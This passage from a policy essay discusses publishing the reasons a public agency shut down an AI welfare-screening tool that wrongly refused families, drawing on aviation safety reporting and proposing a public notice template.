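Protecting trade secrets can justify withholding a model's design or the make-up of its training data, but it is a poor reason to hide how often a public agency's tool wrongly refused people, even if that figure embarrasses the developer. The agency can avoid most disputes by signing a purchase contract that lets it publish test results and the reasons for a shutdown.

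Publishing small numbers can compromise privacy. If the agency reports that the tool wrongly refused one family in a particular village, neighbours may be able to identify the family. The agency can combine the figures for several villages or report "fewer than ten" instead of the exact number.

Legal liability is the most difficult objection to publishing the reasons. A public admission of 600 wrongful refusals gives 600 families the basis for a claim, so the agency's lawyers will probably advise it to say only that it is "modernising its services". An early admission may also be wrong, because the agency may not yet know whether the tool or its caseworkers were at fault. That uncertainty justifies labelling early findings as provisional, but not hiding them from people who need to appeal.

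### Frimpong's argument and the example of aviation

Frimpong's argument for outside enforcement and legal protection applies to his whole decommissioning protocol, including public notices. He expects that only organisations with little to hide will take part unless the law protects reports made in good faith.

The need for enforcement follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a candid report would lead to £150,000 in successful claims against the welfare agency. If the agency stays silent, there is a 20% chance that an auditor discovers the failure, and the agency then pays the claims and a fine F. Publishing is cheaper only if

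0.2 × (£150,000 + F) > £150,000

so the fine has to exceed £600,000. If every closure requires a public notice, a missing notice is easy to spot. With a 90% chance of discovery, a fine of about £17,000 is enough. A rule that covers every closure can therefore work with modest penalties.

Legal protection needs more care, because protection that cancelled the £150,000 in claims would remove the agency's reason to hide its mistakes but leave the families to pay for them.

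Frimpong cites aviation as a precedent for protected reporting. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything. The FAA cannot use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, which shows that many people will report mistakes when they have protection. The total does not show how many accidents the reports have prevented.

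The system supports only part of Frimpong's argument, because it mainly protects individuals who report problems, not airlines that have harmed passengers. After a serious accident, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes the probable cause. US law bars the board's final report from evidence in lawsuits for damages but allows its investigators' factual findings, and the airline may still have to pay.

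Frimpong notes that AI failures are harder to investigate than aircraft failures because they spread through data, routines and human judgement, and often have no clear physical cause. A caseworker who noticed strange refusals may be the only person able to explain them. Caseworkers and engineers should therefore be able to report problems confidentially and without punishment, and an ombudsman or inspector general should write the public account of a serious failure. The law could keep that account's conclusions about blame out of court but leave the logs, test results and individual decisions available to families. This would encourage people to speak openly while still allowing claims for compensation.

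### A usable public notice

A short notice could contain most of what the public needs. For the screening tool, it might look like this:

| Field | What the agency would publish | What it may delay or redact |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and version of the tool, its developer and the agency that used it | Nothing |
| Action | Suspended on 1 April, closed permanently on 30 June; who decided and under which rule | Names of junior staff |
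| Reason | The tool wrongly refused eligible families more often than the rule allowed | Details that would help an attacker, until a fix is available |
| Evidence | The measured error rate, the limit and how the agency tested the tool | Small counts that could identify someone; full results may follow within 30 days |
| Attempted fixes | What the agency and developer tried, and why it was not enough | Trade secrets, if a plain summary remains; may follow within 90 days |
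| People affected | Which applications the tool marked, between which dates, and how to appeal | Nothing, though names stay private |
| Other users | Whether other agencies use the same tool or model | Public naming may wait a few days while the developer warns them |
| Remains | What happens to the records and the model, and whether old marks are still in use | Storage locations and security arrangements |
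| Review | Who will investigate, and when they will publish their findings | Parts that would prejudice a court case, until it ends |
| Redactions | What the agency withheld, on what ground, who approved it and when the redaction expires | Nothing |

The agency should publish the first three fields and the appeal instructions on the day it suspends the tool, even if the only reason it can give is "we are investigating an unexpected number of refusals". It can correct the notice later, keeping the earlier versions online. The families still need letters.

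A reviewer outside the agency, such as an ombudsman, should see the unredacted notice and be able to overrule the agency's redactions. A redaction for security might lapse after 90 days unless the reviewer renews it. If the agency later relabels the tool as low-risk or stops calling it AI, the notice should stay online with the new label and the reason for the change.
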